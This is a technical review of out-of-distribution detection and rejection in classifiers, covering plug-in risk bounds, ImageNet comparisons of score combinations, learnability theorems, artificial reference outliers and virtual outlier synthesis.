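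The most extreme example makes all the known classes equally probable for every input. With ten known classes, the confidence is always 0.1. A threshold of 0.1 or less accepts everything, including inputs that are almost certainly from the missing class, and a higher threshold rejects everything, including inputs that are almost certainly known. Every confidence threshold therefore disagrees with the best selector on some distribution. Using the classifier's largest raw score, before the division, does not solve the problem, because that score contains no information about the outliers either.

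This is a worst case, and confidence often works fairly well. Franc and colleagues (2024) tested a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. When the outliers were plants from classes that ImageNet lacks, confidence was lower for a random outlier than for a random known image 88% of the time. The figure was 72% for a harder set drawn from 980 other categories missing from ImageNet. But the designer cannot tell from the known data which of these cases to expect.

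### Using estimates instead of the truth

In practice the designer has to estimate the class probabilities and the density ratio and put the estimates into the ideal rule. Statisticians call this a plug-in method. Narasimhan and colleagues bound the damage from bad estimates. They replace the density ratio g, which can be infinite, with γ = 1/(1 + g), the probability that an input is known data if known data and outliers are equally common. The bound is:

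excess risk ≤ 2 · (average error in the class probabilities, summed over classes) + 4 · (average error in γ)

The excess risk is the plug-in predictor's risk minus the lowest possible risk, and both averages are over an equal mixture of known data and outliers. Using γ shows which errors in the ratio matter. Mistaking a ratio of 1 for 2 changes γ by 0.17, while mistaking 100 for 200 changes it by only 0.005, and at such high ratios the selector would probably reject the input anyway.

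If the average errors are 0.02 and 0.01, the excess risk is at most 0.08. Errors of 0.05 each raise the bound to 0.30, which makes the guarantee useless when c_in = 0.2, because a selector that rejects everything then has a risk of only 0.2. Half of the inputs in the average for γ are outliers, so a designer with only known data cannot check that error.

To obtain the estimates, Narasimhan and colleagues minimise what they call a decoupled loss, the sum of three terms:

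- the cross-entropy of the classifier on labelled known data
- the cross-entropy of a second output, s(x), for failing to mark known data as known
- the cross-entropy of s(x) for failing to mark outliers as outliers

Cross-entropy is the logarithmic loss that Du uses in place of counting errors. If the true probability of an event is q and the model predicts u, the expected loss is −q ln u − (1 − q) ln(1 − u). Its derivative is zero only at u = q, so predicting the true probability minimises the loss. Minimising the first term therefore gives the true class probabilities. The other two terms have equal weight, so minimising them together gives γ, and the density ratio is (1 − γ)/γ. For example, a γ of 0.8 corresponds to a ratio of 0.25.

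This loss has the same form as Du's objective with α = 1. It doesn't contain c_in or c_out, which appear only in the rejection rule applied after training. If the model is flexible enough to fit the classifier and s(x) separately, multiplying the last two terms by any positive α doesn't move the minimum. In that case, the designer can choose the trade-off after training and change it without retraining. With shared features and limited capacity, α does affect the estimates.

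Training never reaches the exact minimum, so Narasimhan and colleagues also bound the errors that remain. The average error in the class probabilities, measured on known data, is at most √2 times the square root of the classifier's excess cross-entropy. Measuring it there is enough because errors in the class probabilities do harm only on inputs that could be known data. The average error in γ is at most 1/√2 times the square root of the excess for s(x). If both excesses are 0.01, the errors can be as large as 0.14 and 0.07, and the bound on the excess risk is 0.57, which is useless. If both are 0.0001, the bound is 0.057. The result is best read as a guarantee that the method approaches the right predictor as training improves, not that a particular trained network is close to it.

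So there is a version of the combined objective whose minimum gives the designer everything the ideal predictor needs. The catch is the third term, which requires a sample of outliers. (Narasimhan and colleagues estimate it from wild data, unlabelled inputs collected in deployment.)

### The ideal rule on real images

Franc and colleagues (2024) tested on ImageNet whether adding the two scores works better than SIRC, a popular alternative by Xia and Bouganis. SIRC multiplies the classifier's doubt by a factor that grows as the input looks more like an outlier. If the classifier has no doubt, the product is zero however large the factor is, so SIRC would accept an image of a helicopter that the classifier was certain showed a car.

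The researchers trained a new last layer on the features of a pretrained ImageNet classifier to estimate the density ratio. They used clean outliers, with no known data mixed in, from the same collection as the test outliers. They set aside up to half of each collection for training and tested on the rest. Each figure below is the mean of the selective risk and the false acceptance rate, in percent, averaged over every possible minimum acceptance rate for known data. Lower is better.

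| Selector | Used clean outliers | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, weight from the formula | yes | 6.10 | 8.05 | 4.35 | 4.48 | 7.37 |
| SIRC, standard settings | yes | 13.24 | 10.94 | 6.39 | 10.49 | 8.59 |
| Sum, tuned on test data | yes | 5.88 | 6.67 | 4.04 | 4.23 | 5.82 |
| SIRC, tuned on test data | yes | 6.59 | 6.61 | 4.78 | 7.45 | 6.21 |
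| Density ratio alone | yes | 14.14 | 14.04 | 11.22 | 11.75 | 14.00 |
| Confidence alone | no | 17.47 | 13.59 | 9.35 | 12.15 | 11.05 |

With the weight from the formula, the sum beats SIRC on all five collections, by 3.9 points on average. A selector that detected every outlier and ranked known images by confidence would score about 3.5, so the sum's 4.35 on iNaturalist (the plants) is close to the best this classifier allows. The density ratio alone does worse than confidence alone on three collections, because it detects outliers but misses the classifier's ordinary mistakes.

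The tuned rows are less favourable to the theory. When the researchers chose the settings of both methods on the test data, the average gap shrank to one point, and SIRC came out slightly ahead on NINCO, a collection of outliers chosen to be hard to tell from known images. Most of the sum's advantage therefore comes from having a formula for its weight, not from using addition in place of multiplication. The formula is still useful in practice because a designer cannot tune on the test data.

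Every row except the last depends on clean outliers from the tested collection, which the researchers say a designer would not have. They also ran both methods with existing outlier scores that need only known data. The sum then did worse than SIRC in some cases, which does not contradict the theorem, because those scores are not density ratios. On SSB-hard, the set from 980 missing categories, the best such combination with preset weights scored 17.0, barely better than confidence alone, compared with 6.1 for the sum of confidence and a density ratio learned from real outliers.

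## When the combined risk can be learned from known data alone

The score that did best on ImageNet used a sample of real outliers. Without such a sample, nobody can estimate the false acceptance rate, so any guarantee about the combined risk must depend partly on assumptions. A small body of theory shows which assumptions are enough.

### What counts as learnable

Fang and colleagues start with a set of candidate predictors, H, and a family of possible situations. Each situation is a pair of distributions, one for labelled known data and one for outliers. The designer knows the family but not which pair is the real one. A learning algorithm receives n labelled examples of known data and returns a predictor from H, which gives each input either a known label or the label "outlier". The problem is learnable if some algorithm satisfies, for every pair in the family,

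expected combined risk of the returned predictor − lowest combined risk in H ≤ ε(n)

Here ε(n) falls to zero as n grows and must be the same for every pair. The combined risk is again (1 − a)·R_in + a·R_out, where R_in measures errors on known data and R_out measures accepted outliers. The returned predictor must satisfy the inequality for every a from 0 to 1. Fang and colleagues prove that this adds no further restriction if the family already contains each pair at every outlier share.

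### One predictor for every weight

The returned predictor has one R_in and one R_out, whatever a is. Its combined risk, plotted against a, is therefore a straight line. If that line gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable risk at every a, the lowest achievable risk must be a straight line too. It equals the lowest R_in at a = 0 and the lowest R_out at a = 1, so

lowest [ (1 − a)·R_in + a·R_out ] = (1 − a)·(lowest R_in) + a·(lowest R_out)

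Fang and colleagues call this the linear condition. The left-hand side uses one predictor for both risks, while the right-hand side can use a different one for each, so the left is never smaller. The two sides are equal only if a single predictor can (almost) minimise both risks.

Suppose there is one known class, with known inputs uniform on [0, 2] and outliers uniform on [1, 3]. A selector that accepts everything has an R_in of zero, and one that rejects everything has an R_out of zero, so the right-hand side is zero. The left-hand side is the lowest combined risk. Accepting inputs below 1 and rejecting inputs above 2 adds nothing to this risk. The interval from 1 to 2 contains half of the known data and half of the outliers, so accepting it adds a/2 and rejecting it adds (1 − a)/2. The lowest combined risk is therefore min(a, 1 − a)/2, which is 0.25 at a = 0.5, so the condition fails.

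More data would not help, because even someone who knew both distributions exactly would have to decide what to do between 1 and 2 before knowing a. A selector that accepts a fraction s of that interval has an excess risk of 0.3·(1 − s) at a = 0.2 and 0.3·s at a = 0.8, so its excess risk is at least 0.15 for one of these values of a.

Theorem 2 of the paper shows that the linear condition is both necessary and sufficient when the family contains a single pair of distributions. Sufficiency is a limited result here, because the designer already knows what the outliers are. The algorithm in the proof ignores the content of its training sample and returns a predictor chosen in advance for each sample size, so the theorem is about whether one good predictor exists.

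By Theorem 4, the family of all pairs is unlearnable if two predictors in H disagree about whether to accept some input x. This is because the family includes a pair in which every known input and every outlier is x. For that pair, each risk can be zero alone, but the lowest combined risk is min(a, 1 − a). Nobody would expect a selector to catch an outlier that is identical to a known input, but the result doesn't need such an extreme case. Fang and colleagues show that, with one known class and a standard neural network, a single overlapping pair makes a family unlearnable. They conjecture that some overlapping families may be learnable when there are several known classes that overlap with each other.

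### Ruling out overlap is not enough

Theorem 5 shows that the problem usually remains unlearnable even if known data and outliers never overlap. The theorem applies when some predictor in H rejects each input, there is no limit on how many inputs a predictor can accept, and the accept-or-reject patterns in H have a finite VC dimension (a measure of H's flexibility). A finite VC dimension is exactly what makes ordinary classification learnable.

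Fang and colleagues also consider selectors that only rank inputs, and judge them by how often a random known input ranks above a random outlier. This measure doesn't use the unknown weight, but similar impossibility theorems hold for it, with and without overlap, so the weight is not the only obstacle to learning.

For standard neural networks, they find that some network size makes all non-overlapping pairs learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this requirement only technically, since a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, can take about 10^7398 forms. Because any picture outside the training sample might be an outlier, the only safe rule is to accept exact copies of training pictures and reject everything else. This rule works once the sample contains nearly every picture that will occur. Until then,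 it wrongly rejects ordinary new pictures, much as the papaya predictor that memorised its sample fails on new papayas.

Theorem 11 gives a more useful condition for families with a finite number of known distributions, each of which can appear with any number of outlier distributions. Such a family is learnable if and only if it satisfies what Fang and colleagues call compatibility. This means that for each known distribution, a single predictor can come arbitrarily close to the lowest R_in and to the lowest R_out for every outlier distribution that might accompany it. When this holds, the excess risk can shrink almost as fast as 1/√n.

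Compatibility is stricter than the linear condition. Let known data be uniform on [0, 1], let the outliers all be at −0.5 or all at 1.5, and let H consist of half-lines, so that each selector accepts everything above or everything below some point. Accepting everything below 1.2 is perfect if the outliers are at 1.5, and accepting everything above −0.2 is perfect if they are at −0.5. Each pair of known and outlier distributions therefore satisfies the linear condition, but no half-line accepts all the known data and rejects both outliers. The training sample contains no information about which side the outliers are on, so the algorithm has to guess. If H consisted of intervals instead, the algorithm could accept [0, 1] and be right in both cases.

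Fang and colleagues defend the finite family by arguing that researchers only ever have a finite number of data sets. This isn't convincing, because the theorem needs a finite list of exact distributions that is certain to include the true one, and having data sets doesn't provide one. For example, traffic on the same road probably follows a slightly different distribution every day.

### Fixing the weight in advance

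Some of these failures come from requiring a single predictor to work for every weight. Franc and colleagues remove that requirement in their model with a minimum acceptance rate for known data by having the designer set the weight beforehand. They show in Theorem 3 that known data alone is still not enough. If H contains two systems with different selectors, no algorithm is guaranteed to come arbitrarily close to the best system for every possible pair of distributions. Their definition compares the algorithm with the best of all conceivable systems, not just the best in H, which makes the guarantee harder to achieve.

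The failure doesn't depend on that detail, though. Suppose that half of the known pictures show cars and half show buses, that the classifier never confuses them, and that the selector must accept at least 50% of known data. In one city every outlier looks exactly like a car, and in another every outlier looks exactly like a bus. Someone who knew the city would accept only the vehicle that the outliers don't resemble, and would have a false acceptance rate of zero. A selector chosen without knowing the city must accept cars with some probability s and buses with some probability t, where s + t is at least 1. So s or t is at least 0.5, and in the corresponding city the selector accepts at least half of the outliers. The weight is fixed here, so the failure comes from missing information about the outliers.

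Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, also fix the weight. They set aside the known labels and study only the selector. They show that if there is no overlap, a learnable selector and a learnable classifier make a learnable system. Fixing the weight also makes some overlapping families learnable. In the example with [0, 2] and [1, 3], a designer who knows that a is 0.3 can accept everything up to 2.

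If a perfect selector exists, however, fixing the weight makes no difference. A combined risk of η implies that R_in is at most η/(1 − a) and R_out at most η/a, so an algorithm that drives the combined risk to zero at one weight drives both risks to zero. The choice of α matters only when accuracy and reliability conflict, and the right compromise then depends on how common outliers are at each input, which known data doesn't show.

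Garov and Chaudhuri then strengthen Theorem 5 by showing that no algorithm can guarantee an expected combined risk below a·(1 − a) for all non-overlapping pairs, even if H contains every possible selector and the weight is fixed.

Their proof uses known data that is nearly uniform on [0, 1], with a tiny gap somewhere, and outliers that all sit at one point y inside the gap. If the gap is a billionth wide, a million examples drawn from the whole interval would have only a 0.1% chance of landing in it even once, so the sample says almost nothing about where the gap is. Let λ be the highest expected combined risk of the algorithm on any such pair. If the algorithm accepts the point y with probability q, its combined risk is at least a·q when the outliers are at y, so q is at most λ/a. This holds for every y. On average, then, the algorithm accepts at most a share λ/a of the interval and rejects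 at least 1 − λ/a of the known data. That gives

λ ≥ (1 − a)·(1 − λ/a)

which rearranges to λ ≥ a·(1 − a). At a = 0.5 the bound is 0.25. At a = 0.01 it is 0.0099, and a selector that accepts everything scores 0.01. So when a is small, no algorithm can promise to do noticeably better than having no selector at all.

The same construction disproves a conjecture in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang and colleagues, 2022), the conference version of their theory, that compatibility is sufficient whenever H is learnable in the ordinary sense. Garov and Chaudhuri let each candidate accept all of [0, 1] except one point, which can be anywhere in the interval. Because no candidate rejects two points, this H has a VC dimension of 1 and is very easy to learn from labelled data. It also contains a perfect selector for each pair, the one that rejects only y, but the bound of a·(1 − a)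 still applies.

This disproof addresses Garov and Chaudhuri's version of the conjecture, which requires only a good predictor for each pair, a weaker condition than compatibility. Their family does not satisfy compatibility, because the outlier can be anywhere inside a given gap and no single candidate rejects all of those positions. Always placing the outlier at the centre of the gap fixes this. Each known distribution is then paired with only one outlier distribution, so compatibility holds, and the argument for the bound still works.

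### Assumptions that make learning possible

Garov and Chaudhuri also have positive results for a cautious rule that accepts an input only if it could not be an outlier under any pair in the family that fits the training sample. If the family includes the true pair, this rule never accepts an outlier, so the part of the combined risk that nobody can measure is zero. The only possible error is rejecting known data, which a designer can measure with more known data.

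They distinguish two kinds of success. Uniform learnability means that the designer can calculate a sufficient sample size in advance, and that this size works for every pair in the family. Non-uniform learnability lets the algorithm keep drawing known data until it decides that it has enough. It is certain to stop eventually, but there is no advance limit on how much data it will use. Their main results are:

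| Assumption | Learnable if the algorithm decides when to stop | Learnable with a sample size set in advance |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap of more than τ between known data and outliers | Yes | Yes, if known data lies in a region of limited size |
| No overlap, and either density is smooth | Yes | Yes, if known data lies in a region of limited size |
| No overlap, and known data fills a convex region | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
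| No overlap, convex region, and known data has a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions, even if the region is limited |

In the simplest case, a gap of more than τ separates every outlier from all known data. The selector can then accept every point within τ of a training point and reject the rest. It will never accept an outlier, because every training point is known data.

Suppose known data are uniform on [0, 1] and τ is 0.1. The selector wrongly rejects a new known input if none of the n training points is within 0.1 of it. Each training point falls that close with probability at least 0.1 (0.2 if the input is in the middle of the interval, 0.1 if it is at either end). The expected share of known data that the selector rejects is therefore at most 0.9^n, or about 0.5% with 50 training points. The exact figure is about 0.02%, since few inputs are near the ends.

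The same rule needs far more data in higher dimensions. Garov and Chaudhuri's proof divides the region into cells with sides of τ/√d, where d is the number of dimensions, so that any two points in a cell are within τ of each other. One training point in a cell is then enough for the rule to accept every point in that cell, and the sample only needs a point in each cell that contains a meaningful amount of known data. With ten features that each range from 0 to 1 and τ still at 0.1, the side is about 0.032 and there are about 10^15 cells. To reject at most 1% of known data with 95% confidence, this argument requires about 4 × 10^18 examples.

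That figure is pessimistic because it comes from a crude covering. But a ten-dimensional ball of radius 0.1 has a volume of about 2.6 × 10^−10, so if the known data is uniform, the selector still needs at least 18 billion examples to reduce its average rejection rate to 1%. Real data is usually far from uniform, and if it lies close to a low-dimensional surface, the number of relevant cells is much smaller.

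The region has to be limited because of what Garov and Chaudhuri call a no-free-lunch theorem for outlier detection. Suppose there are 3,000 well-separated places, with known data spread evenly over 2,000 of them, outliers over the other 1,000, and a training sample of 1,000 examples. The sample can reveal at most half of the places where known data occurs, and nothing distinguishes the rest from the places where outliers occur. Accepting all the unseen places gives a risk of a, and rejecting them gives a risk of at least (1 − a)/2. No algorithm can therefore guarantee an expected risk below the smaller of these two. In an unlimited region this argument works for any sample size, because the region always has room for more places.

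Smoothness of either density can replace the gap. A density is smooth (Hölder continuous) if it changes by at most C·r^γ between points that are r apart, for constants C and γ that the designer knows. If the outlier density is smooth and there is no overlap, it is zero wherever there is known data, and so at most C·r^γ within a distance r of that data. The designer can accept small cells around the training points and shrink them until this bound makes the false acceptance rate tolerable. If the known density is smooth instead, the designer can accept the regions where training points are dense enough.

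Theorem 12 of Fang and colleagues is a related result that also rules out outliers concentrating at a point. It assumes that H contains a perfect predictor and has finite complexity, and that the density of an equal mixture of known data and outliers stays between 1/b and b throughout some fixed region. For one known class, a simple rule shows why the density bounds help. Among the selectors that accept every training input, the rule picks the one that accepts the smallest volume. With enough data, this selector misses only a small share ε of known data, and because known data is nowhere too thin, it misses little of the volume where known data belongs. It accepts no more volume in total than the perfect selector does, so it can't accept much volume elsewhere. Its false acceptance rate is therefore at most b²·ε. If ε is 1%, this bound is 4% for b = 2 but 100% for b = 10, which makes it useless.

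In the convex rows, the known region contains the straight line between any two of its points, so everything between training points is also known. In one dimension, the selector accepts the interval from the smallest training point to the largest, and the expected share of known data outside it is at most 2/(n + 1), or about 4% with 50 points. In two dimensions, the selector can reject almost every new input. This happens if nearly all the known data lies on the edge of a disc, because a polygon drawn through the training points touches the edge only at its corners. Requiring the known data to have a density rules this out, because the data then can't concentrate on an edge, which has zero area.

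### When fitting the sample is the wrong rule

*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) is directly relevant to empirical risk minimisation. It studies a learner that sees examples of only one of two classes, as in outlier detection with a single known class. It assumes that the set of selectors H contains one that is always right, and examines which such sets are learnable.

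If the learner may return a selector from outside H, it can simply accept an input only when every candidate that fits the sample accepts it. For half-lines, this rule gives the interval between the smallest and largest training inputs, which rejects outliers at −0.5 and 1.5. The earlier failure therefore came from requiring the answer to be a half-line. Garov and Chaudhuri remark that the choice of H does not matter once it contains a perfect selector for each pair, but this example shows that it does matter if the learner has to return a member of H.

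The rule is guaranteed to work if and only if the class of all intersections of candidates has a finite VC dimension. Half-lines meet this condition because their intersections are intervals, but half-planes do not, because their intersections include polygons with any number of sides. So even if a single straight line separates known data from outliers in a plane, known data alone is not always enough to find that line. For example, the known data might cover a circle except for one arc, cut off by a line, that contains all the outliers. If the arc is short enough, the sample would not reveal the gap.

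Requiring the answer to be in H can force the learner to accept a kind of object it has never seen. Suppose each candidate in H accepts only cars, only buses, or both plus exactly one other kind of object. (Ben-David and colleagues give this example with numbers instead of objects.) The sample contains plenty of cars and buses and nothing else, so to accept both, the learner must also accept a third kind. If it always picks trams, it fails wherever the outliers are trams. If it picks at random from 1,000 kinds, it accepts any particular kind of outlier with a probability of only 0.1%.

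This trick generalises. Ben-David and colleagues prove that a set H is learnable in this sense if and only if it meets two conditions. It must have a finite VC dimension, and for any sample there must be a list of candidates that fit the sample, such that only a small fraction of the list accepts any given input that the sample does not force the learner to accept. The length of the list may depend on how small the fraction has to be, but not on the sample.

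For this learner, empirical risk minimisation means returning any candidate that accepts every training input. In ordinary classification, every empirical risk minimiser works when a perfect candidate exists and the VC dimension is finite. Ben-David and colleagues prove that for this learner, no deterministic empirical risk minimiser works for some set H, although another deterministic rule does.

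The vehicle example shows how this can happen. Suppose that one in n known inputs is a bus. A sample of n then contains exactly one bus with probability about 37%. In that case, a rule that fits the sample must accept cars, buses and one further kind of object. A deterministic rule always picks the same kind for the same sample, so it fails if the outliers are of that kind. It does better by ignoring the single bus and accepting only cars, which raises R_in by just 1/n. When there are many buses, the learner can use the number of cars in the sample in place of a random number.

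In this example, the learner should get a known input wrong to avoid accepting inputs it has never seen. Minimising the sample risk alone gives no reason to make this error. This is an argument for adding some second term to the objective, but it does not show that Du's term is the right one.

### Which assumptions real data could meet

Garov and Chaudhuri assume in every row of their table that known data and outliers do not overlap, which is hard to reconcile with smoothness in practice. They mention the normal distribution as an example of a smooth density, but it is positive everywhere, so if known data follows one exactly, it leaves no room for outliers. Real cameras also produce frames so dark or blurred that they could show almost anything. A small overlap may not do much harm, but the theorems as stated do not cover it.

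A gap is plausible for some outliers. Fang and colleagues define far outliers by such a gap, and their examples include photographs shown to a classifier of handwritten digits. Their examples of near outliers include pictures from CIFAR-100 shown to a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes. They say that near outliers may overlap with known data, and that a theory of when they can be detected is an open question. Garov and Chaudhuri's smoothness results partly answer this question, since they allow outliers to come arbitrarily close to known data as long as few of them do. According to *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis also made progress under smoothness, with methods that work for every H with a finite VC dimension if the unknown distribution satisfies a mild condition.

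Convexity is implausible for raw pictures, because the average of two street photographs is a double exposure, which a camera on the road would not normally take. Convexity might hold approximately for the features inside a trained network, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that a gap may appear there too. But a network trained only to classify may not create that gap, as with the dogs in Li and colleagues' experiment.

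Garov and Chaudhuri think their theory may still be too pessimistic, because it lets an adversary choose the worst pair in the family and real benchmarks have no adversary. They propose studying average risk instead. That would probably give better numbers, but someone would have to specify how likely each kind of outlier is. The average would be only as good as those probabilities, which is also the reply to Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem.

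Unlabelled inputs from deployment could supply some of the missing information, but *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that they can't always, for instance when the outliers' scores look just like those of the most unusual known data.

The designer can check some of these assumptions with known data alone. A large sample gives a fair idea of how big the region is, whether it looks convex, and how smooth the known density is, but no information about the gap between the known data and the outliers. Suppose the designer of the one-dimensional selector believes that this gap, τ, is 0.1, but the outliers are all at 1.05, only 0.05 beyond the known data. The selector accepts them if any training point is above 0.95, which happens 92% of the time with 50 training points and more than 99.99% of the time with 200. As the sample grows from 50 to 200 points, the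 selector also wrongly rejects a smaller share of the known data, so it appears to improve on everything the designer can measure.

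## Inventing the missing outliers

The designer of the one-dimensional selector guessed how far the outliers are from the known data. Learning becomes much easier if the designer goes further and assumes a distribution for the outliers, called the reference distribution. The designer can then generate as many inputs from it as training needs, label them as outliers, and train the selector as an ordinary two-class classifier.

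### Why a reference distribution restores the guarantees

Engineers already used artificial outliers as a rule of thumb, for example to train detectors of network intrusions, when Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, worked out what the trick achieves. They call an input anomalous if the density of known data, relative to the reference, is no higher than some level ρ. This relative density is the density ratio upside down, so an input is anomalous if its density ratio is at least 1/ρ. They show that finding these inputs is the same problem as minimising

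[ share of known data rejected + ρ · share of reference inputs accepted ] / (1 + ρ)

Apart from the constant divisor, this is Fang and colleagues' combined risk for a single known class, with ρ as the weight α. The ideal selector for that risk rejects an input when α times the density ratio exceeds the highest class probability. With one class, that probability is 1, so the selector rejects inputs whose density ratio is above 1/ρ.

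Hoeffding's inequality now covers both parts of the risk, as it did with labelled helicopters, but artificial outliers take almost no effort to generate. A million of them are enough to estimate the false acceptance rates of 1,000 candidate selectors to within 0.0023. Steinwart and colleagues also prove that a suitable support vector machine (a standard type of two-class classifier) approaches the lowest possible risk as both samples grow. This holds for every distribution of known data that has a density relative to the reference. They warn that the result justifies artificial outliers only if the outliers come from the same reference that defines an anomaly, and that other ways of generating them may work badly.

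Whether this solves the designer's problem depends on whether the reference is a definition or a guess. A designer looking for hours of unusually rare network traffic can define "rare" relative to a uniform distribution, and that definition can't be wrong. But catching intruders requires guessing what intrusions look like. Steinwart and colleagues call the damage from a wrong guess "model error", and note that a selector can separate known data from the reference almost perfectly and still be poor at catching the real targets.

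Their experiment covers only the easier problem. They collected 16 months of outgoing traffic from one computer, divided it into 11,664 one-hour windows and described each window by 12 features. Their method did much better than a standard one-class support vector machine, which uses no artificial outliers, at nearly every value of ρ. But the outliers in the test were uniform random points from the same reference, not attacks. They wanted a reference that captured anomalous behaviour, but used a uniform one so that they could compare their method with others.

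### The reference decides which inputs look suspect

Suppose a machine sorts cubic parcels with sides of up to one metre. The side length x of ordinary parcels has density 2x on (0, 1], so large parcels are more common than small ones. Two designers choose different references:

| Reference density | Density ratio | Ratio at x = 0.1 | Ratio at x = 0.9 | Rejected at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (uniform) | 1/(2x) | 5 | 0.56 | sides below 0.50 m |
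| 3x² | 3x²/(2x) = 1.5x | 0.15 | 1.35 | sides above 0.67 m |

The smallest parcels are the most suspect under the uniform reference and the largest are the most suspect under the other, even though neither designer has made a mistake about the known data.

A wrong guess about the outliers can be worse than no selector. If the outliers have density 3x², the first designer's machine accepts 75% of ordinary parcels and 87.5% of outliers. Rejecting a quarter of all parcels at random would catch twice as many outliers. The machine would still have a false acceptance rate of 50% on a fresh sample of uniform outliers, as its designer expected.

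A designer who estimates only the density of known data and rejects inputs where it is low is still choosing a reference, the uniform one, and what counts as uniform depends on the units. Assuming that the volume x³ is uniform, for example, gives the reference 3x². So a designer who records side lengths and rejects low densities will reject the smallest parcels, and one who records volumes will reject the largest. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) cite a general result by Le Lan and Dinh that such a change of variables can reorder densities arbitrarily. It does not affect the density ratio, because it multiplies both densities by the same factor.

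Zhang and colleagues prove that every score, including the true density, does no better than chance against some outliers. In one example, the known data follows a round bell-shaped distribution in a plane, and the outliers lie on a diagonal line at the same range of distances from the centre. The density depends only on that distance, so it can't separate the outliers from the known data. The ratio of the outliers' density to the known data's density is the best possible score for those outliers, but it must still fail for others.

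They also found a case where a worse estimate of the density detected outliers better. They treated the output of an image-generating network as known data, so that they could calculate its true density, and used photographs of celebrities as outliers. The true density ranked a random known image above a random celebrity photograph 96% of the time. The density from a second network, trained only briefly to imitate the first, did so 98% of the time, because the second network's errors happened to lower the density of the celebrity photographs more than that of the known images.

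None of this applies if known data and outliers never overlap and the designer knows the true density, because that density is zero for every outlier and no reference is needed. Zhang and colleagues think that CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, does not overlap with pictures of house numbers. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 still give house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 pictures, which the researchers attribute to estimation error.

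They show how small this error can be with an example of a million equally probable known images and 10,000 outliers. If a model moves just 1% of the total probability from the known images to the outliers, spread equally, each outlier becomes more probable than each known image. Yet the average log-likelihood of the known data, which training maximises, falls only from −13.816 to −13.826. So even without overlap, a reference can help by making training penalise errors that barely lower this average, but only where the reference has inputs.

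Researchers working with density models have tried references such as perturbed training images, the output of an image compressor and large general collections of photographs. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, defend the resulting ratios as a principled method, not merely a fix for bad density estimates. The parcels suggest that the method is principled, but it still rejects the wrong inputs if the numerator is wrong. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, found that training on perturbed inputs fails for some collections of outliers.

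### Virtual outlier synthesis, step by step

Generating realistic pictures of unknown objects is hard, so Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, generate lists of features instead. VOS stands for virtual outlier synthesis. For an object detector, each round of training works as follows:

1. The detector converts each object into a list of features, which are the outputs of its last layer but one. VOS keeps the features of 1,000 objects from each known class and computes their mean. It also computes one covariance matrix, which describes how features vary together and is the same for all classes. The mean and the matrix define a Gaussian distribution for each class.
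2. VOS draws 10,000 points from each Gaussian and keeps the one with the lowest density as a virtual outlier.
3. The detector's last layer turns the features of known objects and virtual outliers into a score f_k for each known class k. VOS combines the scores into one number, the energy: E = −ln Σ w_k·exp(f_k). It learns the weights w_k during training, because some classes are much more common than others.
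4. A small network φ converts the energy into the probability that the object is known, 1/(1 + exp(φ(E))). The logistic loss is the average of the usual logarithmic loss over known objects, plus its average over virtual outliers.
5. VOS multiplies this logistic loss by β, adds it to the detector's usual losses and updates the whole network. The features change as a result, so the next round fits new Gaussians.

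Two objects can have the same confidence but different energies. Suppose there are three classes and every w_k is 1. An object with scores of 5, 0 and 0 has a confidence of 0.987. Subtracting 5 from every score gives 0, −5 and −5, which leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises the energy from −5.01 to −0.01. The added term can therefore raise the energy of outliers without changing how the detector classifies anything.

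Du and colleagues motivate the energy by saying that it tracks the log density of known data. This is true only if the class scores encode that density. Ordinary training does not ensure that they do, because adding the same number to all of an input's scores leaves the training loss unchanged. Here, the logistic loss gives the energy its meaning.

The 2022 paper and Du's thesis both contain a misprint that matters to anyone implementing the method. Known objects are meant to have negative energy and virtual outliers positive energy. But the error-counting loss printed just before the logistic loss (equation 4.5 in the thesis) adds the share of virtual outliers with positive energy to the share of known objects with energy at or below zero, so minimising it would reward the selector for getting everything wrong. Both inequalities should be reversed. The logistic loss itself is correct, and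 because φ is learned, the boundary does not have to be at zero energy.

The logistic loss gives known objects and virtual outliers equal weight. A sufficiently flexible selector that minimised it would therefore output a transformed version of the density ratio, with virtual outliers as the reference, as with Narasimhan and colleagues' decoupled loss. VOS restricts the selector to the energy, so it can reach this ideal only if the energy contains all the relevant information. Steinwart and colleagues' guarantee also assumes a fixed reference, but the reference in VOS changes whenever training changes the features.

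### How far out the virtual outliers are

Du and colleagues illustrate VOS with three clusters of points in a plane, where the virtual outliers should surround the known data at a visible distance. The picture is misleading for a real network because a Gaussian distribution behaves differently when there are many features.

Measure the distance d of a feature list v from its class mean μ in units that allow for the covariance matrix Σ:

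d² = (v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ)

For a draw from an m-dimensional Gaussian, d² is the sum of the squares of m independent standard normal variables. Each square has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so d² has a mean of m and a standard deviation of √(2m).

With 1,024 features, d² has a mean of 1,024 and a standard deviation of about 45. A draw whose d² is three standard deviations above the mean, at about 1,160, lies at a distance of 34.1, only about 6% farther out than a typical draw at 32. The least likely of 10,000 draws, which VOS uses, is about 9% farther out than a typical draw. With only two features, it would be about three times as far out.

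*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) also discusses how samples from a high-dimensional distribution fall in its typical set and almost never where its density is highest. For a Gaussian, the typical set is a thin shell around the mean. VOS generates its virtual outliers at the outer edge of that shell and none near the centre or far away, though real outliers could have features in either place.

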